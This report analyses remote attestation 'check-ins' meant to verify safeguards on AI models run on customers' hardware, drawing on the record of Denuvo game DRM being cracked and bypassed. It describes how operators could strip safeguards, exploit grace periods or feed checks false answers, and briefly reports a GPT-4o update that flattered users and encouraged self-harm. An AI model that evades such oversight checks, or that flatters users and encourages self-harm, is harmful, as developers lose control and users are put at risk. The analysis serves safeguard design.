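# Remote Safety Attestation of Deployed AI and the Lessons of DRM Circumvention

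## What a safety check-in is and what it would have to prove

A safety check-in is a repeated exchange between a computer that runs an AI model and a server that checks whether the model's safeguards are still in place. The computer belongs to someone other than the model's developer, such as a bank, and the server belongs to the developer or someone the developer trusts. The model may keep running as long as the computer's answers pass the server's checks. The idea draws on two older technologies. One is remote attestation, in which a machine sends signed evidence about the software it has loaded. The other is digital rights management (DRM), which limits what buyers can do with their copies of works such as games and films.

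Developers have begun to deploy some of their most capable models on customers' premises. Can a server that receives a check-in from such a model every few days verify that the model's safeguards are intact?

### Safeguards and the places where models run

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from doing harm. Some safeguards are built into the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, by training it to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model, such as filters on requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, and limits on who may use the model and how much. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from a government body that tests advanced models, defines safeguards slightly more narrowly, as technical measures that keep users from eliciting harmful information or actions. It divides them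 into three types: system safeguards limit what people with access can get from the model, access safeguards keep people out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time.

Developers use several safeguards at once because each one sometimes fails. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, summarises tests in which sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

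A safety check-in has to account for where each safeguard is located. A trained refusal is part of the model's weights, while a filter is usually a separate program that may or may not run alongside the model. Monitoring requires someone to store records of use. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a scheme for detecting misuse that keeps the data in cloud infrastructure under the customer's control, so the safeguard depends partly on equipment that Anthropic does not run. Anthropic wants the monitoring partly because thieves steal business customers' credentials, and such theft is hard to detect without seeing the traffic.

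How much the developer can see and do depends on who controls the machine. A hosted model runs only on servers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can find out who its customers are, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. A check-in adds little here, since the developer can inspect its own servers.

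An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Casper and colleagues explain that users can easily switch off external filters and, with enough further training, undo any model's safeguards. The developer also cannot recall copies. At the time of their paper, people were downloading OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no equivalent of the GPT-4o reversal for it. Casper and colleagues put open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones.

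A licensed deployment falls between these. The model runs on a customer's own hardware under a contract with the developer. According to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was to be the first leading proprietary model available on customers' own premises, at a time when Anthropic and OpenAI did not support this for their latest models. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* include a licence for software on systems that the customer owns, operates or manages and that Google has approved in writing. The customer is then the operator, meaning the party that runs the model and controls the machine. A check-in is most useful here because the developer can no longer observe the machine but still has a contract with a known customer.

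Some deployments fall between a hosted model and one the customer controls. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, reported that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) can now run Claude inside their own data centres while AWS deploys, operates and manages the system. By Wheatley's account, neither AWS nor Anthropic can see the customer's data, so this is not quite a hosted model.

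### One check-in, step by step

The usual vocabulary for such exchanges comes from RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's protocols, published it in January 2023. It is an informational document, "not an Internet Standards Track specification", though people often call it a standard. It defines roles and leaves message formats to others. The attester is the machine whose state is in doubt. It sends evidence to a verifier, which judges that evidence, and a relying party acts on the judgement, for example by opening or refusing access. An endorser, typically the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the machine's ability to produce reliable evidence, and a reference value provider supplies the values that the verifier should expect.

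In a licensed deployment the operator's machine would be the attester, and the developer's server would probably be verifier and relying party in one, which the architecture allows. A single check-in would run like this:

1. The verifier sends the machine a nonce, a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The machine measures what it has loaded. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if even one bit of the software or the weights has changed.
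3. A protected part of the machine signs the measurement together with the nonce, using a private key whose pedigree leads back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurement with the expected value.
5. If everything matches, the verifier grants permission, perhaps as a key that unlocks the weights or as a signed pass with an expiry date. Otherwise it refuses.

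The nonce is there to stop the machine from sending an old, good answer again. It does this well, but it dates only the signature. A machine may have taken its measurement at start-up, weeks ago, and signed it this morning. Birkholz and colleagues therefore add two intervals together:

(t_judged − t_nonce) + (t_signed − t_measured) < threshold

The verifier can use its own clock to time the first interval, from sending the nonce to judging the evidence. It has to rely on the machine's report for the second interval, which is the machine's own delay, so the sum of the two is useful only if the verifier already has reason to trust that report.

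Researchers have built most of these steps for language models. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a small Llama model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the chip can attest to. They wanted to let users confirm that the model answering them was the one an auditor had tested. In their protocol, the TEE hashes the weights as they load and aborts if the hash differs from the audited one. Memory limits forced them to use a compressed version of the model. A compressed model has a different hash from the original even if it behaves similarly, so the protocol needs an extra signed statement to link the two hashes. Running the model this way cost 21.7 times as much as ordinary use on a graphics chip, though Schnabl and colleagues think that graphics chips with TEE support could bring the overhead down to about five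 times.

### The four requirements

When a check passes, the developer can conclude that the safeguards are intact, and rely on the check-in to keep them intact, only if four conditions hold: the measurement is accurate, the signing key is secure, the measured item is what makes the model safe, and the operator loses something by refusing to check in.

A true measurement needs a measuring component that the measured software cannot reach. Birkholz and colleagues ask for the two to be isolated from each other so that the software cannot falsify its own measurement. This is difficult because different components often do the measuring and the signing. A trusted platform module (TPM), which stores keys and signs a record of what a computer loaded at start-up, relies on another component to measure the software. Designers usually address this with a chain in which each layer of software measures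 the next before starting it, beginning with code that is hard to change. An error early in the chain makes every later measurement unreliable.

The key matters because the verifier sees only signatures, never the machine itself. Anyone with a copy of the key can sign the expected measurement on behalf of a computer that is running something else. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many cases even a device's owner must be unable to extract its keys. They also raise the risk of exposure at the factory, where the manufacturer installs the key or the chip generates it. The developer therefore has to trust the chip's manufacturer, as Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge of their own design. If a key does leak, the verifier can revoke it, meaning stop accepting it, but only after learning of the leak.

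Even an accurate measurement signed with a secure key may measure the wrong thing. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes attestation for AI systems that help score research proposals. This would provide evidence that the right model processed the right input, but not that its decision was good. Safety attestation has the same limit. A hash of the weights will expose an operator who has retrained the model to drop its refusals, but it gives no information about a filter that runs as a separate program. To cover the filter, the machine would also have to measure that program and show that requests actually pass through it. A decision to close a suspicious account cannot be hashed because it is not a file. A safeguard can also stay the same while people find new ways around it, which is why the AI Security Institute recommends that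 developers reassess their safeguards regularly.

Finally, failing a check-in must have consequences for the operator, and the developer can withhold only what the operator does not already have. RFC 9334 gives an example close to the AI case, in which a manufacturer ships a machine learning model in encrypted form and a server releases the decryption key only after a successful attestation. An operator who fails that check has a file it cannot use. Industry is trying to build this for AI weights. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposal from the company OPAQUE, though its public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips. If the operator already has a readable copy of the weights, the developer is limited to what the contract provides, such as withholding updates, suing, or ending the business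 relationship. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model has usually not agreed to check-ins, and the developer has no key left to withhold.

### The owner as the adversary

Most computer security protects the owner of the machine. A company attests its laptops before they join its network to guard against malware and theft, and if a laptop fails the check, the company wants to know and will repair it. RFC 9334 describes a device with a watchdog, a timer that forces a restart when good attestation results stop arriving. The restart is meant to free the device from malware that has taken control of it, so the owner has good reason to leave the watchdog on.

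With DRM, a publisher sells a copy of a game, and code on the buyer's computer checks whether the game may run. The buyer controls that computer, can study it for as long as they like, and may want the check to fail without anyone noticing. Any public defeat of such a protection is a break, whether someone removes the check or feeds it false answers, and game publishers have dealt with breaks for decades.

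With a licensed AI model, the party being checked also owns the machine on which the check runs. Birkholz and colleagues note that someone with a device in hand has more ways to attack it, so a verifier may trust machines on its own premises and distrust identical ones that belong to others. In their machine learning example, the possible attackers include the customer. The same messages pass over the network whoever owns the machine, but when the party being checked owns it, nobody at the far end has an interest in reporting a fault.

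An AI developer is in some ways better placed than a game publisher. Wheatley names the Turkish bank Akbank as an early customer for Claude on its own premises, which helps the bank meet strict data rules. A regulated bank probably has more to lose from breaking a contract than a player has from copying a game. If the threat is a rogue employee or an intruder with stolen credentials, the bank may also share the developer's interests, and the check-in then works much like ordinary security. It is harder to make the check-in work against an operator who wants to remove the safeguards.

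### When a check cannot finish

Sometimes no verdict arrives. Birkholz and colleagues list an unreachable verifier as one way attestation can fail, along with evidence that does not pass. An outage gives no information about the safeguards, but the system must still either keep running, which engineers call failing open, or stop, which they call failing closed.

If a model keeps running after missing a check-in, an operator with something to hide can easily avoid the check by staying offline. If it stops, its users depend on the developer's server, and a hospital could lose a working system because of a fault on another continent. The default in RFC 9334 is closer to stopping, since the relying party assumes that a machine does not comply until a valid result shows otherwise.

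The common compromise is a grace period. Suppose the machine must check in every T days and may keep running for G days after a missed check. An operator who removes the safeguards just after a successful check, then stops checking in, can run the altered model for up to T + G days. With a check every three days and four days of grace, that is a week, even if all four requirements hold. Shortening either period reduces this time, but more innocent outages will then end in a shutdown. No schedule can eliminate the gap because, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, a machine's state can change immediately after it has produced its evidence.

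How secure the stop is also depends on where it happens. If the developer's server withholds a key, the operator cannot tamper with that refusal. But if a program on the operator's machine is supposed to detect an expired pass and shut the model down, that program needs the same protection from the operator as the measurement does.

Many customers, meanwhile, are looking for models that will keep running. *Google expands on-premises AI for sovereign data needs* (Tarre, 2026) reports on a Google survey of more than 1,400 senior IT leaders, in which 48% were prioritizing infrastructure that controls where data resides. Some of these buyers also worry about dependence on foreign suppliers. Google offers them an air-gapped version of its system, with no link to Google or the public internet, and tells them that it cannot shut that version down remotely. Neither a check-in nor a refusal can reach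 such a system. The connected version runs on the customer's existing hardware while Google manages the software, so a check-in could use that connection.

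## How long game copy protection has lasted

Computer games provide one of the longest public records of checks that run on other people's machines. Since 2014, much of that record has concerned Denuvo Anti-Tamper, made by a company in Salzburg, Austria. The company grew out of a Sony subsidiary that had developed SecuROM, an older copy protection system. The software firm Irdeto bought the company in January 2018 and took on its 45 employees.

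Anti-tamper software makes a program hard to alter. A game usually has some DRM already, such as a check that the player bought it from a particular online shop, but a skilled person could cut that check out of an unprotected file. Denuvo's developers build further checks into the game's own code, where they are much harder to remove. When a buyer first starts the game, it contacts a server, which returns a token that works only on that buyer's hardware. Replacing the processor or motherboard can make the computer look like a different machine, and each licence covers five machines in 24 hours.

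This resembles a single check-in, except that no protected chip signs the answer. *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* (Tom's Hardware, April 2026) reports that Denuvo runs like any other application and installs no drivers, so the buyer controls everything underneath it.

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (Biddle, England and colleagues, 2002) sets out two conditions that a scheme tying software to one machine must meet. The owner must be unable to fake whatever identifies the machine, and unable to edit the code that checks it. Crackers, the people who break these protections, have defeated Denuvo in both ways. For years they mostly removed the checks, but since late 2025 some have left the checks in place and given them false answers.

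In December 2014 Denuvo acknowledged that crackers eventually get through every protected game, and in 2018 it described its job as protecting initial sales. A big game makes most of its sales in the first month or so, when publishers have the most to lose. Publishers are paying for a delay, so the natural measure of the product is the number of days between a game's release and its first public crack.

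### Twelve years of breaks

Before Denuvo, copy protection rarely delayed cracks for long. According to Tom's Hardware, someone with moderate skill could get past an old-fashioned disc check in an afternoon. An exception was *Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory*, released in 2005 with StarForce protection, which went uncracked for well over a year.

*FIFA 15* became the first game with Denuvo in September 2014. In December the Chinese group 3DM announced that it had broken the protection and released an unlocked copy of *Dragon Age: Inquisition*. The work had taken about a month, very long by crackers' standards. Denuvo's developers then improved the product. By January 2016, 3DM's founder was giving up on *Just Cause 3* and warning that there would soon be no free games left to play.

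The mood changed within seven months. In August 2016, Business Insider's *Hackers are playing a cat and mouse game* described how a 19-year-old Bulgarian who called himself Voksi had found a workaround for several Denuvo games. By his own count, more than 650,000 people used it before Denuvo closed it a few days later. Soon afterwards a group broke *Rise of the Tomb Raider* outright, which Denuvo couldn't undo because nobody could recall the unlocked copies. Tom's Hardware credits the 2016 version of Denuvo with about a year and a half of immunity. That is too generous if it means that no game was cracked, but most new games did seem safe for a while.

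In 2017 the delay before a game was cracked shrank from months to weeks and then to days. An update to *Mass Effect: Andromeda* added a newer version of Denuvo, and Techdirt's *Denuvo Strikes Back* reported that it was setting crackers back. But that autumn they broke *FIFA 18*, *Total War: Warhammer II*, *Middle-earth: Shadow of War* and *South Park: The Fractured but Whole* on the day each came out. In *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*, the security expert Schneier (2017) called Denuvo probably the best protection for games but said crackers regularly broke it within a day. He also mentioned a coming version that might give publishers more time.

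*Assassin's Creed Origins*, released in October 2017, combined Denuvo with two other layers of protection and wasn't cracked until February 2018. But by July 2018 crackers often needed only days or hours again, according to Techdirt's *Latest Denuvo Version Cracked Again By One Solo Hacker* (2018). In early 2019, *Devil May Cry 5*, *Metro Exodus* and the remake of *Resident Evil 2* were all cracked within a week of release.

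A few of the quickest breaks resulted mainly from how publishers released their games, rather than from weak protection software. Crackers broke *Hitman 2* before its official release because people who had pre-ordered it could already play. Bethesda, the publisher of *Rage 2*, sold the game with Denuvo on Steam but without it in its own store. An unlocked version appeared immediately, and two days later Bethesda removed Denuvo from the Steam version too.

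The slowest years for crackers came next, from 2020 to 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, apparently only two people were actively working on Denuvo in that period: Empress, who calls herself a young Russian woman, and later someone who uses the name voices38. Most protected games went uncracked, and the rest were cracked long after release. Empress was largely inactive after 2023, and in late 2025 she announced that she would stop working on Denuvo.

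In December 2025, a collective called MKDev published a proof-of-concept bypass for *Persona 5 Royal*. It left Denuvo in the game but used software running beneath Windows to give Denuvo's checks false answers. Others applied the idea to *Borderlands 4* and then to new releases, bypassing the protection in *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Crimson Desert* on launch day. The retailer Galaxus, citing the games site IGN, reported that *Pragmata* was bypassed before its release.

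In April 2026 HotHardware wrote that crackers could remove or bypass Denuvo in every single-player game it had protected, not counting virtual reality titles. The article cites only unnamed "multiple reports", so the word "every" is weakly supported. The general picture is better supported. TechSpot described a fan forum's list of unbroken Denuvo games shrinking by the day, and reported that DenuvOwO, the main group behind the bypasses, was releasing tens of them daily. That rate can't have lasted long, if it was ever right, because the group's listed total in September was just over 60 games.

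To use the bypass, people had to switch off several of Windows' security features, and Tom's Hardware reports that popular distributors of pirated games refused to carry such releases at first. Irdeto promised a stronger version that would need no deeper access to players' computers. A *Mega Man Star Force* collection was apparently somewhat harder to break and delayed DenuvOwO for days instead of hours. HotHardware relayed a report that some games might start to require an online check every 14 days.

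Removing the protection altogether was still slow in most cases, but it was getting faster. On 22 May 2026 voices38 removed it from *Lego Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* on launch day, which nobody had managed with a Denuvo game since *Hitman 2*. In July DenuvOwO and another cracker released a method for Linux computers that reportedly worked with 173 protected games.

Here is the time from release to the first public break for ten of these games. A minus sign means the break came before the official release.

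| Game | Released | Days to first public break | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory* | March 2005 | 424 | StarForce, before Denuvo existed |
| *Dragon Age: Inquisition* | November 2014 | about 14 | one of the first Denuvo games |
| *Rise of the Tomb Raider* | January 2016 | more than 180 | improved version of Denuvo |
| *Middle-earth: Shadow of War* | October 2017 | 0 | one of four big games to fall on release day that autumn |
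| *Assassin's Creed Origins* | October 2017 | about 100 | two further layers of protection |
| *Final Fantasy XV* | March 2018 | −4 | fell before release |
| *Hitman 2* | November 2018 | −3 | early access for advance orders |
| *Resident Evil Requiem* | February 2026 | 0 | bypass, one hour after release according to Tom's Hardware |
| *Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection* | early 2026 | a few | bypass |
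| *Lego Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* | May 2026 | 0 | removal |

The time it takes to crack a game's protection has varied widely rather than shrinking steadily. Protection on one big game from October 2017 lasted zero days and on another about 100, and the worst year for publishers came shortly before their best ones. A publisher who used the previous year's results to predict how long its own game's protection would last could easily have been wrong by months in either direction.

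### What a delay is worth

William Volckmann, an economist and mathematician at the University of North Carolina, estimated the monetary value of these delays in *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, published in the journal *Entertainment Computing*. He examined 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to heise's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long*. Publishers seldom disclose weekly sales, so he used user reviews and player counts as proxies, as KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* reports.

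Simply comparing cracked and uncracked games could understate the harm of cracking if crackers went for the most popular games first, because those games would have sold well anyway. Volckmann therefore checked whether anything about a game explained how fast its protection was broken. He found nothing that did and, according to TechSpot, used this randomness to make his estimate. If the timing of a crack is close to random, a game cracked in week three can be compared with similar games that were still protected then, and the difference in revenue from that point on is a fair estimate of what the crack cost.

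The revenue lost when a game's copy protection is broken depends heavily on how soon after release the break happens. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) puts the loss at about 20% of total revenue for a break in the week of release, 5% for a break six weeks after release, and almost nothing at twelve weeks. For a game that would earn $100 million if its protection were never broken, protection that lasts six weeks instead of failing in the first saves about $15 million, and lasting another six weeks saves at most $5 million more.

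News reports quote three different averages from the study, and it is easy to mix them up:

- The 20% is the fall in total revenue when a break comes very early, compared with what the game would have earned unbroken. The FPS Review's *Piracy Causes a 20% Drop in Game Revenue, Denuvo DRM Research Finds* quotes the study to this effect.
- The 19% in KitGuru's report is the average loss per week once a break is available.
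- The 15% is an average across the whole sample. TechSpot describes it as the share of total revenue that Denuvo protected. heise gives the same 15% with a median of 20%, but describes both as the shortfall over the first twelve weeks.

The weekly and total figures fit together reasonably well. Suppose that a break costs 19% of whatever revenue is still to come. Then

loss as a share of total revenue ≈ 0.19 × share of revenue still to come

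A break on release day costs about 19% of total revenue, close to the reported 20%. A loss of 5% at six weeks implies that about 26% of the revenue was still to come (0.05 ÷ 0.19), so the game had already earned roughly three quarters of its money. This arithmetic is rough, since the weekly loss may change as a game ages, but it explains the twelve-week limit. By then very little revenue is left for pirates to reduce, even though they haven't lost interest.

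Volckmann concluded that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, a finding that Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* also highlights. According to TechSpot, some publishers, including Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix, already use Denuvo for a game's launch and remove it some months later. This may save them money, because some Denuvo contracts reportedly include monthly charges.

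Every game in the study's sample had Denuvo, so the study compares protected games that were cracked early with protected games that were cracked late or never. It can't show how much a publisher would lose by launching with no protection, though The FPS Review applies the 20% loss to that case. It also can't count the sales lost because some players refuse to buy anything with Denuvo. Reviews are an imperfect proxy for purchases. The data end in 2022, when a publisher could still reasonably hope for twelve weeks without a crack, and the bypasses came three years later.

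### One break for everyone

A publisher may sell a million copies of a game, but the protection has to fail on only one of them for copies to spread. Biddle and colleagues, all four then at Microsoft, made this point in a 2002 paper on the "darknet", their term for every channel through which people pass on copies, from file-sharing networks to discs that students lend each other. They presented the paper at a workshop on digital rights management, as LWN's *Microsoft examines the Darknet* noted at the time.

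"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" assumes that some fraction of users will get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy, that users will copy it if they can and if it interests them, and that fast connections link users to each other. If all three assumptions hold, every protection system will leak popular works, and the copies will reach people who have no technical skill.

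The first assumption sounds strong, but it needs very few experts. Suppose that each buyer has one chance in 100,000 of being able and willing to break a protection and share the result, and that these chances are independent. With N buyers, the probability that at least one of them does it is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^N

If one buyer in 100,000 could break a game's protection, the chance that at least one buyer could do it would be about 99.995% among a million buyers and about 0.02% among twenty. The one-in-100,000 rate is invented, and real skill is far less evenly spread, but the gap between the two results shows why market size matters so much. Biddle and colleagues restrict their claim to mass-market works with "thousands or millions of practically anonymous users" and explicitly exclude military, industrial and personal secrets.

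A work can also get out before anyone applies the protection. For example, the crackers of *Rage 2* could start from a copy without Denuvo.

The paper's most useful idea for reading the timeline is "break once, break everywhere". A protection is weak in this sense if what someone learns from breaking one copy lets everyone else break theirs, and strong if that knowledge works only on that copy. DVD encryption was weak. After someone broke it, the code for doing so spread to websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although American law in principle made it a crime to develop such tools.

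Once someone unlocked a Denuvo game, that version worked for everyone who downloaded it, but for years unlocking one game did little to help with the next. According to TechSpot, voices38 explained that removing the protection from a modern game such as *Doom: The Dark Ages* is still complex and slow, and the work largely starts again with the next game. Only two people were doing this work, so they never got to most games. The bypass uses much the same method on one game after another, which cut the time to break each additional game from weeks or months of expert work to hours. That probably explains why Denuvo's protection collapsed so suddenly in early 2026.

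Biddle and colleagues argue that the usefulness of copy protection depends on how easily people can share copies. Even a weak system would work very well if people could share only within small isolated groups, while even a sophisticated one would be pointless if copies reached every interested user instantly. Actual sharing falls between these extremes, and in 2002 it was closer to the isolated one than it is now. Most people had slow modems, so renting a film for a few dollars was usually a better deal than downloading it. Lawsuits had also shut down Napster, the first big music-sharing service, by targeting its central index. Connections have since become fast enough to download very large games.

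They also made an exception for business customers, because companies mostly try to obey the law and will police their own networks. A bank running a licensed AI model is more like those customers than like someone playing a game.

The slow years are harder to reconcile with the darknet argument. Many popular games went unbroken for years even though millions of people owned them and had fast connections. Those games were eventually broken when the bypass arrived, which is consistent with the argument, but the argument doesn't indicate how long that will take. The timing is what matters to a publisher who needs twelve weeks of protection.

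### Do valuable games fall sooner?

It seems obvious that crackers would attack the most valuable targets first, and Biddle and colleagues suggested something like this about the systems of their day. They wrote that most DRM had lasted for months or years, but had protected material that hardly anyone wanted. The one system that protected something valuable, the DVD's, was cracked soon after computers and networks could handle video.

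Volckmann found that more expensive games were not cracked faster than cheap ones, and neither were games with better user ratings, heise reports. According to TechSpot, popularity, genre and gameplay also made no apparent difference. Once crackers had taken an interest in a game, how quickly they broke its protection appeared random.

That last condition matters because a game's value could affect whether anyone tries to crack it without affecting how long the crack takes. The publishers of all 86 games also thought them worth the cost of Denuvo, so the sample contains few games that nobody wanted. The study therefore provides little evidence about the difference between desirable and worthless games, which is the contrast Biddle and colleagues had in mind. With only 86 games, it could also easily miss a modest effect of price.

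Still, in individual cases, the version of the protection software and whether someone with the right skills happened to be free seem to have mattered more than the game's value. *Assassin's Creed Origins* and *Middle-earth: Shadow of War* were both major releases from the same month, and the obvious difference was the extra protection on *Origins*. In 2026 the *Mega Man* collection, which apparently had tougher protection, outlasted *Resident Evil Requiem*, a far bigger game.

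So the evidence from games gives no good reason to expect a more valuable target to be cracked sooner, as long as it is valuable enough for someone to try. The evidence doesn't rule this out for targets worth vastly more than a game, because the sample included none.

### What the dates leave out

Each date in the timeline is when someone published a break. The timeline leaves out crackers who broke a game and told nobody, and it doesn't show when others had a working method but waited weeks to release it. The first break may therefore have come earlier than the published date, but not later. This hardly matters to game publishers, who lose almost no sales to a secret break. It would matter much more to anyone who needs to know whether a check still works on every machine.

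A game that nobody has broken after two years may have excellent protection, or no cracker may have looked at it. The second explanation must have been common during the slow years, because two people could not work through the whole catalogue. In 2026, Denuvo turned out to be much weaker than the long list of unbroken games in 2024 had suggested.

The record also depends heavily on a few individuals. In 2018 Techdirt credited Voksi alone with much, if not most, of the work of breaking Denuvo, whose company had recently counted 45 employees. When Denuvo sued voices38, a person or group, in September 2026, it listed at least 26 games that voices38 had broken, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). With so few people involved, an illness, an arrest or a loss of interest can add months to the average delay before a game is broken, even if the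 software doesn't change.

DenuvOwO, a recent example, disbanded later that September, reportedly because of the lawsuit, although it was not being sued. In *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, Sobiraj (2026) mentions a forum user who thought outsiders could take over its work without much difficulty, and reports that another group, RUNE, had also learned to defeat Denuvo. If so, the loss of any one group now matters less than it did in 2023. Court-approved requests to Discord, Reddit and Steam for information about voices38 produced no name, and at the end of November Sobiraj reported in *Denuvo versus voices38* that new cracks were still coming out.

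## What regular server check-ins add

A Denuvo game receives a token when it first starts, and that token normally lasts until the buyer changes the computer, so a copy can run offline for months. In late April 2026, when bypasses existed for almost every Denuvo-protected game, reports appeared that three games from the publisher 2K needed a new token every 14 days. This is the closest public precedent for a safety check-in, because software on somebody else's machine stops working unless a remote server keeps renewing its permission.

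### The 14-day tokens

Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected* names the three games as *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*. Andreh, a developer of the bypass, first made the claim on Discord, according to Notebookcheck's *Denuvo bolsters DRM in Steam games, even as hypervisor achieves piracy milestone*. Neither article quotes 2K or Denuvo, and VGC's *As hackers say they've cracked Denuvo DRM* attributes its account to Tom's Hardware. The evidence is thin, although a bypass developer would be among the first to notice such a change.

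Like the older kind, an expiring token works on only one computer, but it also has an expiry date. Code in the game checks that date at each start, which doesn't require a connection. Once the date has passed, the game won't load until the player goes online and gets a new token, which lasts another 14 days. VGC points out that people who haven't played for two weeks may be locked out of the game on a handheld such as the Steam Deck if they have no connection.

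Tom's Hardware wrote that the bypass could not imitate this check, because the answer has to come from Denuvo's servers. The bypass gives false answers to checks that run entirely on the player's computer, which already holds everything needed for a convincing answer. A server can sign tokens with a private key that never leaves the company, and it can check sales records to see whether anyone bought the copy. Controlling the player's computer doesn't give access to the key or the records, so it doesn't help anyone make a new token. The reports don't describe Denuvo's token in this much detail, but a well-designed one would work this way.

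Notebookcheck disagreed and wrote that the change would not affect piracy, since the bypass tricks the protection into approving the machine. It didn't explain how the bypass would produce a fresh token after the old one expired, so Tom's Hardware has the better argument. Hitmarker's *Denuvo reportedly adds mandatory 14-day online checks* also described the check as a new obstacle for pirates.

This obstacle is limited because the code that reads the token and determines whether the game runs is still on the player's computer. Tom's Hardware noted that someone could remove that code, though this would take a full crack of the game. The altered copy and every copy made from it would then run offline permanently, even after the token expires.

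The token made these games harder to break, since full removal was still usually much slower than a bypass. But it came late. Volckmann found that a break costs a publisher money during a game's first twelve weeks on sale, and the newest of the three games, *NBA 2K26*, had been out since September 2025, far longer than that. 2K may have been trying out the token on games with little revenue left to lose.

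Little public information exists about what has happened to the three games since. On 8 May, Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* predicted that the same people would defeat the new check too. When Denuvo sued voices38 in September over 26 games, VGC named eleven of them and two others that voices38 had cracked since Denuvo drew up its list. None of the three 2K games was among those thirteen. This is weak evidence that the tokens worked, because the 2K games could be among the other fifteen in the lawsuit, and crackers may have had little interest in old basketball games.

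2K seems to have since moved away from Denuvo. *NBA 2K27* came out without it, the first time in several years, according to the Russian news item *Irdeto теряет клиентов* ("Irdeto is losing customers") on PlayGround.ru. PlayGround.ru's *Take-Two удалила защиту Denuvo из PGA TOUR 2K25* reports that 2K's parent company also removed Denuvo from a golf game. If both items are right, the publisher with the most direct experience of these tokens did not use them in its next basketball game. The reason is unclear and could be Denuvo's price, the bypasses or trouble with the tokens.

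2K added the tokens to games that people had already bought, and Techdirt objected that the update changed how the games worked offline. It also relayed a claim that neither the Steam pages nor the licence agreements properly disclosed the change. An AI developer could avoid this dispute by writing the check-in interval into the contract before delivering the model.

Such a contract would also need a way to end. James (2026), in *Your digital game library is yours, until it's not*, notes that distributors can revoke a player's licence for a digital game at any time. A copy that never contacts a server keeps running even after its licence is revoked. With a 14-day token, revocation takes effect within two weeks on any copy whose checks are still in place.

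### PlayStation's 30-day timer

In the same week, PlayStation owners found a 30-day timer on newly bought digital games. Players tested it by keeping consoles offline, and early reports suggested that each new game would need renewal every 30 days. Sony took almost five days to respond, according to Push Square's *PS5 confirmed to be affected by game expiry issue* (2026). A company representative then said that each purchase needs one online check to confirm the licence, "after which no further check-ins are needed" (Game File, *Sony clarifies recent PlayStation DRM update*).

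Sony did not say why it had added the timer. The most popular theory among players, according to VGC's *PlayStation finally explains 30-day timer for digital games*, is that it stops pirates from keeping a permanent licence after getting a refund. PlayStation automatically refunds buyers who ask within 14 days and haven't installed the game. The new system first issues a temporary licence and replaces it with a permanent one only after the refund period ends. One player's tests suggested that this happens no sooner than 15 days after purchase, which fits the theory. Sony had not confirmed that timing when Game File and Push Square reported its statement.

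If the theory is right, one check is enough for Sony because a purchase becomes final when the refund period ends. But an operator can remove an AI model's safeguards at any time after a check.

### Always-online games

Earlier rules were stricter. In March 2010 the publisher Ubisoft released *Assassin's Creed II* and *Silent Hunter 5* for PCs and required players to stay connected the whole time, even when playing alone. If the connection dropped, the game paused. Within days, attackers flooded Ubisoft's servers with traffic, and for several hours some buyers couldn't start their games. Ubisoft said 95% of players were unaffected. In April crackers released a version of *Assassin's Creed II* that ran without Ubisoft's servers, so people with pirated copies could play through an outage that would stop paying customers. Ubisoft later dropped the rule, and in 2012 said that since June 2011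 its PC games had needed only one online activation.

The people who attacked those servers had no part in the agreement between Ubisoft and its customers, yet they could stop the customers' games. A safety check-in would create a similar vulnerability. Someone could disable a hospital's AI model by attacking the developer's verifier, without touching the hospital's own network.

*SimCity*, a city-building game from Electronic Arts (EA), also needed a constant connection when it came out in March 2013. Far more people tried to play than the servers could handle. For days, buyers waited in queues or lost their connections, and EA switched off some features, including the fastest game speed, to reduce the load. EA also added servers and offered early buyers a free game. Its studio Maxis defended the connection requirement by saying the servers did a significant share of the game's calculations.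 Players soon found that a city would keep running for a while without a connection, and a year after the launch Maxis released an official offline mode.

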